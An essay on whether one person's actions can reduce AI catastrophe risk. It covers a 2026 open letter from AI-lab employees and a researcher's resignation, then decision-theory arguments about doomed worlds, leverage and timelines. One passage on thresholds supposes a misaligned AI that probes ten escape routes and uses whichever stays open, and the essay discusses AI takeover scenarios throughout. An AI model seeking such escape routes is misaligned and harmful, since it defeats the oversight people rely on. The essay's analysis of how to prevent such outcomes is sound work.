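On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

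A list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Journalists rounded the number down to more than 1,000 employees (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), more than 1,100 (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*) and more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This rounding worked much like Kagan's crates, since if journalists round down to the nearest hundred, a signature has about a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 to the figure they print. But it is doubtful that any official would have responded differently to 1,200 names than to 1,100, so there may well have been a buffer between the headlines and the government.

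OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request within days, but the letter probably didn't persuade either of them. Axios reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The day it was published, Altman said in a podcast that developers might have to set a slower pace. Nolan thinks the break-in caused much of the alarm inside the companies. It may therefore explain both the letter and much of what followed.

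The government's response has been modest, and President Trump was still opposing global rules in November. Nobody has shown that the letter contributed to the companies' own pauses in the autumn.

The letter's clearest effect was to show employees and executives how many of their colleagues, including those at rival companies, were worried. One signatory, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the example of the ten laboratories, common knowledge could make each one think the others were more likely to pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi says he became more hopeful, partly because the number of signatures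 was evidence of support he hadn't known about.

Not all 1,324 signatories wanted a pause, though. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had talked to didn't. Leo Gao of OpenAI did want to slow the race, and wrote that no one was willing to stop alone. thezvi credits the letter's cautious wording with bringing together people with these different views, because it separates preparing to slow down from slowing down and doesn't spell out the threat of extinction. If blunter wording would have halved the number of signatures, the few people who drafted the letter had far more influence than a typical signatory.

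### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation is a better test of what one person can do, because he acted alone. He announced it on 8 September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that his post had over 115 million views. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not personally seen it compromise on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He gave up his shares in Anthropic but still owns some in OpenAI.

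Some of what followed was clearly a response to him. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his claims. One was Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk then appeared in newspapers around the world. Hubinger might have published such a figure anyway, but probably not that week or to so many readers.

Coxon also testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He told the council that on the current path people would more likely than not lose control of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that Menin asked the companies' four representatives to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none could. But Menin said that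 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, so the council's legal power brought them there. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings, so the council would have heard the argument without Coxon.

Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council is considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch". Before crediting Coxon with lowering the risk from AI in this way, we would have to show that his testimony changed a bill, that the bill became law, and that the city law affected what the companies built.

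The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the post brought together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation, after a decade of hearings had failed to. The article appeared four days after the post, and the fact that the senators came together after the post is weak evidence that the post was the cause. CBS News reports that Sanders and Casar had already announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

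The public had other reasons to worry about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a growing backlash over data centers, electricity bills and jobs, which had made AI a central issue in the November elections. Coxon may have become a public face of that backlash, and perhaps directed some of it towards the danger of extinction. His effect can't be measured without knowing how the autumn would have gone without him, and no comparison comes close to showing that.

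Coxon's case is also a poor guide to what the next resignation would achieve. Fortune notes that several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years, but people remember the resignation that drew 115 million views more easily than the ones that drew a few thousand. If one resignation in fifty has an effect like Coxon's and the rest have almost none, the expected effect of another resignation is about a fiftieth of his.

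The earlier resignations may have mattered more than they seemed to. If the public takes notice only after several insiders have given the same warning, the people whose resignations drew little attention were as necessary as Coxon. In the same way, when exactly 25 people buy a chicken, the first customer is as necessary to the butcher's order as the 25th. But the summer's break-ins could have made people listen to Coxon even if nobody had resigned before him.

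Coxon hoped to influence other researchers. He urged them to "call for different conditions", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and asked whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that it is all happening anyway. That excuse is the inefficacy argument again. A researcher who says her leaving wouldn't slow the company down, because someone else would do her job, should also accept that her staying adds little to what the company achieves. And if she stays because she would do the job more safely than her replacement, she believes that one person can make a difference.

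## Why worlds where no action helps drop out of a choice

A researcher wondering whether to resign, as Coxon did, usually doesn't know whether anyone can still prevent a catastrophe. It may come whatever she does, or alignment may be so easy that nobody needs her help. People often advise her to ignore both possibilities and plan for the worlds in which her choice matters. The argument for this advice is sound, but it settles less than many people think.

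### The cancellation argument

To compare action A with action B, subtract the expected value of B from that of A, world by world:

EV(A) − EV(B) = sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × [V(A, *w*) − V(B, *w*)]

Here V(A, *w*) is how good things are in world *w* if she does A. If A and B turn out equally well in some world, the bracket is zero for that world, so the world adds nothing to the comparison, however probable it is. She can leave it out and still get the right answer.

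Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives the example of someone offering to bet you that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so accepting is as good as declining. You therefore need to consider only the case where the world goes on, and in that case you would want the bet because you would win. This is true whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 99%, as long as taking the bet doesn't affect it.

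The statistician Leonard Savage called the general idea the *sure-thing principle* in 1954. In his example, which Pearl (2016) quotes in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, a businessman wonders whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result.

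In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) distinguish this informal idea from the exact postulates Savage used to support it. The postulate behind the cancellation argument, P2, concerns two acts that have the same result unless some event happens. It requires that a person's preference between them should not depend on what that shared result is. If the event is that the researcher's choice affects the outcome, her preference should be the same whether the shared result in all other worlds is extinction or a flourishing civilisation.

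P2 is contentious, and most alternatives to expected utility theory weaken it. The best-known case against it, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, is a choice between two options in a draw from 100 tickets. Option A pays $1 million on every ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the other 89. Many people choose A because its payout is certain. If the 89 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people prefer B, even though A and B still pay the same as each other on those tickets. Someone who values certainty in this way might take more risks if she thought most worlds were doomed, since no option could then guarantee a good outcome. Doomed worlds don't affect the choice of someone who maximises expected value, because they add the same amount to the expected value of every option.

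### An example with three kinds of world

Suppose the researcher assigns a 60% probability to doomed worlds, 25% to safe-by-default worlds and 15% to contingent ones. Avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1,000,000 units, and failing is worth nothing. She can join a project that would raise the chance of success in contingent worlds by 0.1 percentage points, say from 50% to 50.1%.

| World | Probability | Chance of success without the project | Chance of success with it | Expected gain |
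|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Safe by default | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Contingent | 15% | 50% | 50.1% | 150 |

The project raises the total expected value from 325,000 units to 325,150. The whole gain comes from the contingent worlds (0.15 × 0.001 × 1,000,000). If she instead assigned a probability of only 10% to doomed worlds and 75% to safe ones, the gain would still be 150 units. The probability of doom therefore affects the project's value only by changing how much probability is left for contingent worlds.

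A rival project that raised the chance of success by 0.3 points in the same worlds would gain 450 units. It would be three times as good as the first project whether contingent worlds had a probability of 15%, 5% or one in a million. If the two projects cost the same, she can choose between them without knowing which figure is right. Two donors who disagree sharply about how likely doom is can still agree on which project to fund, provided they agree about what each project would achieve in the contingent worlds.

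### Costs in doomed worlds

Choosing between projects is easier than deciding whether to take on either of them. Suppose the project requires a sacrifice worth 100 units, perhaps in lost salary or time with her family. She makes that sacrifice in a doomed world too, so joining the project and staying out of it are no longer equally good there. Joining is 100 units worse. Over all the worlds, the comparison is

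0.60 × (−100) + 0.25 × (−100) + 0.15 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

so the sacrifice is worth making. If contingent worlds had a probability of only 5%, the expected gain would be 50 units, and she would lose 50 on balance. She breaks even at 10%.

The cancellation argument still holds in this case. It lets her ignore worlds in which her options turn out equally well, but once one option requires her to give something up, there may be no such worlds. The same would be true of Gallow's bet if signing the papers meant missing a last dinner with your friends, and you would then care a great deal about whether the world was going to end tonight.

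When projects differ in cost, the probability of doom can change which one is better. Suppose the rival project costs 350 units instead of 100. At 15%, it has a net gain of 100 units, compared with 50 for the cheaper project. At 11%, it loses 20 units while the cheaper project still gains 10. The two are equally good at 12.5%.

The size of a sacrifice can also depend on which world the researcher is in. If she gives away her retirement savings, she loses little in a world where everyone dies before she retires. Suppose the savings are worth 100 units to her if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. With contingent worlds at 5%, safe ones at 25% and doomed ones at 70%, her chance of living to spend the money is about 27.5%. Her expected loss is then 27.5 units, and a project that gains 50 is worth funding. But if the project instead takes up her evenings with her children for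 the next few years, and those are also worth 100 units to her, she loses all 100 even if the world is doomed, so the project isn't worth it. A high chance of doom therefore reduces the expected loss from some sacrifices, mostly those where the loss comes late.

### The inflated gain

She gives up 100 units whether or not the world is contingent, but the project gains 1,000 units (0.001 × 1,000,000) only if it is. It is easy to overlook this by assuming that the world is contingent before weighing the sacrifice, which makes giving up 100 units to gain 1,000 look like an excellent trade.

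She can correct the mistake in two ways. She can multiply the gain by 15% and compare 150 with the cost of 100, or she can leave the gain at 1,000 and divide the cost by 15%, which makes it about 667. Both comparisons favour the project. If the probability of contingent worlds were 5%, both would count against it, since the gain would be 50 against a cost of 100, or 1,000 against 2,000. The uncorrected comparison of 1,000 with 100 favours the project at any probability, even one in a million, when the expected gain would be a thousandth of a unit.

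The error also grows as she narrows the set of worlds she has in mind. The project changes the outcome in only one in a thousand contingent worlds. If she assumes she is in a world where it does, the gain becomes 1,000,000 units and nearly any sacrifice looks reasonable. Someone who says she is planning for the worlds where her work is decisive may have made this assumption without noticing, although it has only a 0.015% chance of being true.

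Estimates for real careers can contain similar mistakes. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* considers scenarios in which safety work is plausibly important, and gives alignment researchers together a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned. It divides this chance by the expected number of people in the field to estimate what one researcher contributes. A commenter objects that an additional researcher would probably add less than the average, because 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. If 500 people had an 8% chance and 1,000 had a 10% chance, the thousand would contribute an average of 0.01 percentage points each, but the last 500 would add only 0.004 each. Even the corrected figure applies only within the scenarios in which safety work is important, so someone deciding whether to change careers has to multiply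 it by the probability of those scenarios before comparing it with what she would give up.

### Differences in the excluded worlds

The researcher can leave a world out only if her options turn out equally well in it, including their side effects. In the example, a side effect that made each doomed world worse by 250 units would cancel the project's gain (0.60 × 250 = 150). So would a loss of 600 units in each safe-by-default world, which is only 0.06% of the value of success. A regulation that was unnecessary in those worlds and delayed useful medicines could easily do about that much harm.

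Actions can still have side effects in doomed worlds because a takeover leaves other things undecided, such as who survives and how much suffering follows. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a forum discussion, raises the worry that safety work might make vast suffering more likely, because lowering the risk of extinction keeps open futures in which some kinds of suffering are possible. One participant adds that research on teaching AI systems human values could make the worst outcomes more likely. Nobody knows how large the effects are, and safety work might well reduce suffering overall. But someone who takes suffering seriously can't assume that these effects are zero just because a project does nothing to stop a takeover.

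Important things may also be undecided in worlds that are safe by default. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the idea that futures divide neatly into very good ones and nearly worthless ones. It points out that different groups may end up sharing the future's resources, and that this century might lock in values or institutions for a very long time. If so, people could still make a safe future better or worse. A project that made it 0.1% better would gain 250 units from the 25% of worlds that are safe by default, more than the researcher's project gains from preventing catastrophe. Those worlds therefore drop out when the choice is between two ways of preventing a takeover, but they still count when one of the options is to improve a future without a takeover.

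### When the choice changes the odds

The formula also uses the same probability for each world whichever action she takes. Pearl illustrates what can go wrong with a case from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The businessman now thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances in the coming election. The purchase would be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand because it makes the disaster more likely.

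An AI company could make the same mistake when it decides whether to race. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Rivals race | Rivals pause |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 10 | 110 |
| The company pauses | 0 | 100 |

Racing is 10 units better in both columns, but it can still be the worse choice if it makes rivals more likely to race. If the company's racing raises the chance that they race from 40% to 60%, racing is worth 50 units on average and pausing is worth 60. With these values, racing is the better choice only if it raises that chance by less than 10 percentage points.

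Campaigners can make this mistake too. Someone who counts every world without a strong AI law as doomed, and then ignores those worlds, overlooks that her campaign might get the law passed. To use the argument properly, she has to sort worlds by facts she can't change, such as how hard alignment is or how legislators would respond to a campaign.

Her choice may also be evidence about which world she is in without affecting it. If she finds herself giving up, she might infer that people like her are giving up everywhere and that doomed worlds are more likely than she thought. Jeffrey wanted to restrict the sure-thing principle to cases with no such connection between acts and worlds. Pearl considers this restriction excessive, and thinks the principle requires only that the act not cause the probabilities to change.

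This dispute can affect the calculation more than the project does. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has chosen it, whereas *causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes. Suppose that learning she has joined the project would lead the researcher to move one percentage point of probability from doomed worlds to safe ones. An evidential calculation would add 10,000 units to the project's 150, while a causal one would add nothing, because joining doesn't make any world safer in this way.

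Gallow shows that keeping the sure-thing principle has a drawback in such cases. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria and knows that one of two generals has orders to burn it. He also knows from history books that it did burn. If he decides to stop the general on the left, he can infer that the one on the right had the orders, and so he should have stopped that one. If he switches to the general on the right, the same reasoning favours stopping the one on the left. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies the principle, but its recommendation here changes as he changes his mind. Gallow proves that, under some modest assumptions, any theory that satisfies the principle has this instability. A donor comparing two charities is rarely in such a position, because she learns very little from her choice about how hard alignment is.

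### Keeping the original beliefs

Leaving doomed worlds out of a calculation is no reason to think them less likely. If a journalist asks the researcher how probable a catastrophe is, she should still answer 67.5%, which is the 60% for doomed worlds plus half of the 15% for contingent ones. She can ignore the 60% when choosing between two equally costly experiments, but she needs it when deciding how much to save for retirement.

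She also needs it to notice when a sacrifice is no longer worthwhile. If new evidence lowers the probability of contingent worlds from 15% to 5%, she should leave the project that requires her to sacrifice 100 units. She can't respond to that evidence if she treats the contingent worlds as the only ones. Yudkowsky thinks people who adopt one convenient assumption in this way tend to adopt more.

### "Affectable worlds"

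The forum post *Senses of Alignment By Default* applies the idea to AI policy. It orders five views on how difficult alignment is, from most optimistic to most pessimistic. The first is that highly intelligent systems will be aligned more or less automatically. The second is that companies' ordinary commercial incentives are enough to prevent disaster, and the third is that these incentives are enough when combined with normal concern among employees and normal regulation. The fourth is that alignment requires special but feasible effort. The fifth is that alignment is so difficult that catastrophe is likely unless governments radically restrict AI development.

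*Affectable worlds* are those where human choices make the most difference, and the post argues that these are mainly the worlds where the fourth position is true. In them, alignment would fail without special effort but would probably succeed with it. The post's author gives this position slightly less than a 50% chance of being right, but thinks it may still matter most in deciding where to spend money and effort.

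Affectability in this sense is a matter of degree, so most of the other worlds don't cancel out completely. In worlds where commercial incentives and ordinary regulation would probably be enough, additional effort would have diminishing returns, according to the post, but could still help. In worlds where alignment is intractable, restrictions on AI development could help, although they face immense coordination problems. Such worlds should count in proportion to their probability and the difference the options make in them.

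The researcher can ignore a world only if none of the options she is considering would make a difference in it. Suppose her 60% of doomed worlds includes 20% in which her technical project is useless but a treaty campaign would raise the chance of success by 0.1 points. The campaign would gain 200 units there, more than the 150 that her project gains in its own contingent worlds. If she had dropped those worlds because alignment research can't help in them, she would have missed the whole case for the campaign. The cancellation argument doesn't show whether a treaty campaign would really help that much.

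The post's formula for an intervention's expected value multiplies the probability of a world by the intervention's value in that world and by its tractability. This works for ranking what equally costly interventions achieve in a single world. To decide whether to adopt one, a policymaker would have to add up its effects in all five kinds of world, including any harm, and subtract its cost. The post partly makes up for this by recommending a portfolio, with most of the effort going to the affectable worlds, some going to preparing for harsher ones, for example by developing ways to monitor AI development, and policies designed to do no harm if alignment turned out to be easy. The author also worries that measures meant for the intractable case might backfire if alignment is tractable. That risk differs between options, so it has to stay in the sum.

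### Which world gets saved

So far, success has been worth 1,000,000 units in every world where it happens. The economist Philip Trammell questions this kind of assumption in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Someone who prevents a catastrophe saves only the worlds in which it would otherwise have happened, and the future in those worlds may be worth more or less than average.

In his example, people may become steadily more peaceful, or human psychology may ensure that wars and mass torture keep recurring. Suppose the peaceful hypothesis has a probability of 70% and would make the future worth 100 units, while the violent one has a probability of 30% and would make it worth 20. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting one saves a future worth 76 units on average.

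A nuclear war that ends civilisation is more likely if people are violent. If its probability is 20% on the violent hypothesis and 1% on the peaceful one, about 90% of the worlds in which it would happen are violent, so preventing it saves a future worth only about 28 units on average. If the violent future were worth −100 units, the average future would still be worth 40 units, but the average future saved from nuclear war would be worth about −79. In this extreme case, Trammell compares the risk of war to a fuse that turns off the lights before the family burns.

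These figures leave out the billions of people alive today whom the war would kill, and most people would think those deaths reason enough to prevent it. One commenter objected to the example because many nuclear risks come from accidents, which are poor evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that there might then be little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another argued that culture and science can change human behaviour a great deal over centuries, so a war narrowly avoided now is weak evidence about the distant future. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against relying much on the example, but his general point doesn't depend on the example.

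The point can change decisions about AI. Lukas Gloor, commenting on the post, suggests that alignment research has the most impact in worlds where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy, and that those worlds contain people who would build misaligned AI without the researchers' help. Such people might later misuse an aligned system or build a dangerous one. If this lowers the value of success in contingent worlds from 1,000,000 units to 400,000, the researcher's project gains 60 units, which is less than the 100 she sacrifices. Success there would need to be worth at least about 667,000 units to justify her sacrifice.

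Gloor takes this as a possible reason to combine alignment research with efforts to spread a safety mindset and build leading teams that care about safety. Trammell similarly observes that efforts to make people more compassionate reduce the risk of war only if they change people, so the worlds they save tend to be good ones. Another commenter guesses that this way of thinking would favour work on AI over work on nuclear war, and count against alignment methods that risk producing an "almost aligned" AI.

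One critic doubts that any of this is necessary, because the value of the long-run future may depend mostly on very general facts, such as that people and other agents usually seek what makes them happier. If so, the future would be about equally good whichever catastrophe someone had prevented. Trammell thinks this may be right, but that someone has to do the analysis first. Gloor often uses Trammell's reasoning but isn't sure it has ever led him to a useful conclusion, since it requires very difficult predictions about new technologies.

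Gloor also suspects that there is "something a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds in which one's own contribution is pivotal. The researcher is right to do this when judging what success is worth, because her contribution brings about success only in those worlds. She goes wrong only if she then forgets how improbable they are, or what she gives up to contribute in all the others.

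## Weighing worlds by difficulty and timing

The cancellation argument shows that the researcher can ignore worlds in which her options turn out equally well. To rank the others, she needs to know how probable each world is and how much *leverage* she has in it, meaning how much difference a unit of effort makes if that world is the actual one. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from effort aimed at that world. Suppose alignment is moderately hard in worlds with a total probability of 40% and very hard in worlds with a total of 10%. If an hour of her work achieves six times as much in the very hard worlds, she should prepare for those, because 10% × 6 is more than 40% × 1.

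Leverage is usually much harder to estimate than probability. Most attempts start from how difficult alignment is or how soon powerful AI will arrive.

### Difficulty

A common model makes the chance of success, *p*, a *logistic function* of the gap between the progress people have made on alignment, *x*, and the difficulty of the problem, *d*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. The chance of success, *p*, is close to 0 when progress is far behind difficulty, 0.5 when the two are equal, and close to 1 when progress is far ahead. The gain from a small step of progress is the slope of the curve, *p*(1 − *p*).

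| Chance of success now | Slope | Chance after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.1% |

The same small step toward safety is worth about 25 times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. The step is very unlikely to be enough in a nearly hopeless world and very unlikely to be needed in a nearly safe one. Someone who expects alignment to succeed should therefore prepare for worlds where it is harder than she expects, and someone who expects it to fail should prepare for worlds where it is easier. They can do this without changing their minds about how likely those worlds are.

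In the formula, *p* is the chance of success at a given level of difficulty, which is easy to confuse with a person's overall probability of success but can be very different from it. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy (99% success), a 20% chance that it is middling (50%) and a 60% chance that it is very hard (1%). Her overall probability of success is 30%, and putting that into the formula would give a slope of 0.21. But the average slope across her three cases is only 0.058, so using the overall probability would make her work look nearly four times as useful as it is. The middling worlds account for 86% of the correct average and the very hard ones for 10%, though the very hard ones are three times as probable.

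The slope measures the value of a step of progress, but an hour of work may produce a larger step in some worlds than in others. If progress grows with the logarithm of total effort, one more worker among *N* adds a step proportional to 1/*N*. If 1,000 people are preparing for worlds with even odds and 20 for worlds with a 10% chance of success, one more person adds 0.25/1,000 in the first case and 0.09/20 in the second, which is 18 times as much. The neglected worlds would be the better choice unless they were much less probable. Some work, such as training new researchers, helps in both kinds of world.

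### Thresholds

In the logistic model, progress builds up smoothly on a single scale, and each step adds the same amount to the log odds of success however much work remains. A problem with a sharp threshold doesn't behave like this. If a technique works only when complete, and that takes exactly 100 steps, the first 99 leave the chance of success at zero.

Uncertainty about the threshold smooths the curve, as it did for the employees' petition, but not necessarily into a logistic shape. In the petition example, every threshold was equally likely, so each extra signature added the same amount to the chance of success, whether or not the odds were near even. The logistic curve is right only if people think the threshold is most likely to be near a particular value and less likely the further it is from that value.

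An intelligent opponent can also create a threshold. If a misaligned AI has ten ways to escape and looks for all of them, closing nine may achieve almost nothing, because it will use the tenth. The training process doesn't search for ways to cause harm, so partial measures can still help there. If half the models it might produce are dangerous, a method that halves their share lowers the risk of getting one from 50% to 25%.

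Success may also depend on solving several problems. With four independent problems and a 50% chance of solving each, the chance of solving them all is about 6%. Raising one of those chances to 60% adds 1.25 percentage points to the overall chance. If the other three chances were 90%, the same improvement would add 7.3 points. So a partial solution to one problem is worth more in worlds where people are likely to solve the others, though someone who looked only for the worlds in most trouble would conclude the opposite.

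### The case for short timelines

In this field, *timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some decisive level. Many people argue that one person can do more if that happens soon. Fewer people will have had time to start working on the problem, and governments will have done less, so each contribution will be a larger part of the total. It is also easier to see what would help, because if powerful AI arrives in two years, we probably already know the companies that will build it, the methods they will use and the politicians who will be in charge.

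Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks doom unlikely should expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it does and 5% if it comes later. The early worlds then contain two-thirds of the total risk, and the logistic slope is about five times as steep there (0.24 against 0.05). But if the risk is 95% in the early worlds and 60% in the later ones, the later worlds have the steeper slope, again by a factor of about five. Short timelines can therefore be the better target for an optimist and the worse one for a pessimist, even if they agree about when AI will arrive.

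Delaney also argues that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse. People who prepare for 2028 and turn out to be wrong still have time to make new plans. This is a good reason to do the urgent work first, but some projects for the 2040s, such as building a movement, take decades and have to start before the 2030s.

People can also easily exaggerate how much influence one person loses as the field grows. The effective altruism community, from which much of the field comes, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A researcher whose resources didn't grow would have a much smaller share of the total by then. But a researcher who trains others, or a donor who invests and raises more money, may increase their resources as fast as the field grows and so keep their share. The loss of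 influence would be greater if governments and large companies eventually joined in with far greater resources.

### 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, accepts much of this case but argues that it omits the value of success. The note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, which extends Trammell's question about which world gets saved to differences in timing. In each scenario, the value of work against an AI takeover is the reduction in the probability of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future that people would have without one.

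To estimate that value, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of it comes from futures close to the best possible. They then multiply four probabilities, shown here with Taylor's figures for 2027: that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost everything (76%); that no war, pandemic or similar catastrophe ruins civilisation (97%); that enough people with good values have power (57%); and that those people keep those values and reach good bargains with others (50%). The product is 0.21.

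| Value of a future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both authors rate 2035 highest. If AI automates research by 2027, they expect its abilities to grow very quickly afterwards, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045 China is more likely to lead in AI, and they expect power to become more concentrated if it does. Taylor's four figures for 2045 (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to 0.16, so the printed 0.14 seems to be a mistake, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.

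By Taylor's estimates, a success in 2035 is worth 29% more than one in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. A person who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The probability of each scenario also matters. If she thinks 2035 is one and a half times as likely as 2027, then by MacAskill's figures she would have to achieve about 2.3 times as much in the 2027 scenario before it deserved more of her effort.

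Taylor and MacAskill think that people who already know the field and can start at once may well pass this test, and should focus on short timelines. Donors probably shouldn't, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. With more time, new organisations could put the money to use, and donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while still under human control. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045, because people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to prepare. But they warn that the safety community may have less influence over AI projects by then, especially if governments run them or the leading ones are in China.

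The authors call the note rough, describe many of the numbers as guesses, and say their simplifying assumptions are too strong. They add that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They think the main lesson is that the calculation should include the value of the future, whatever its exact size.

Taylor's estimates are between three and five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more confident that people with good enough values will have power (57% against 16% in the 2027 scenario). This gap matters less for choosing between dates, because that choice depends on the ratio between each person's estimates for different years, and their ratios are much closer. But they worked on the note together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

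The assumption about near-best futures matters more. Someone whose main aim is to keep eight billion people alive would value preventing a takeover about equally in all three scenarios. They could then compare only the reductions in risk, and 2035 would lose the main advantage it has in the note.

### Adjusting for leverage

To compare dates when planning a career, tlevin (2026) proposes in *Timelines to what?* asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then adjusting for how much one's own work could affect them. The example starts with a rough estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who assigns 15% of the importance to decisions made before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later ones. He thought AI had about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research by September 2028, but he places most of the importance later because people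 will still have major decisions to make about how to use AI.

The post then multiplies the importance of the earliest period by 3 and of the last period by one third, leaving the middle two unchanged. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each by this total gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The multipliers thus raise the period before 2029 from 15% of the importance to 44% of the adjusted weight.

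The multipliers have little evidence behind them. They adapt the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and tlevin writes that they are quite possibly "totally wrong". Other choices give very different results, even with the same distribution of importance:

| Multipliers (before 2029, 2029–2036, after 2036) | Weight before 2029 | Weight 2029–2036 | Weight after 2036 |
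|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| 2, 1, ½ | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 3, 1, ⅓ | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| 10, 1, ¹⁄₁₀ | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| ⅓, 1, 3 | 3% | 26% | 71% |

The last row might suit a student with no useful skills yet, or a pessimist who thinks people can do almost nothing if AI arrives early.

A decision can be much more sensitive to the multipliers than the table suggests. The post considers someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would then make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. A simple calculation assumes transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033. Under that assumption, she has seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it, so the two options are tied.

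With Greenblatt's distribution, starting work at once gives her 15 units of importance before 2029 and 45 from 2029 to 2036, for a total of 60. The degree gives her nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45, or 63, afterwards, so it is slightly better. The two options are equal if work before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much as later work. If it counts three times as much, starting at once gives her 90 and the degree still gives her 63. The degree would then have to double her effectiveness to match starting at once.

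A planner could also count the same consideration twice. If Greenblatt considers early decisions important partly because few people will be ready for them, multiplying their importance by 3 because few people will be working on them partly counts that shortage twice. To avoid this, a planner would have to estimate importance as if every period received the same amount of effort.

Timing forecasts are also unstable. In April, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). If he likewise raised the importance of decisions before 2029 from 15% to 30%, their adjusted weight would rise from 44% to 65% with the same multipliers. A plan that is only slightly better under today's numbers may therefore not stay better for long, and people who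 have already started a plan should consider what they would lose by switching.

### Toby Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. He recommends assigning probability to a wide range of dates, as many forecasters known for short timelines already do. By his reading of one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, AI has a 28% chance of matching top human experts at nearly all mental tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

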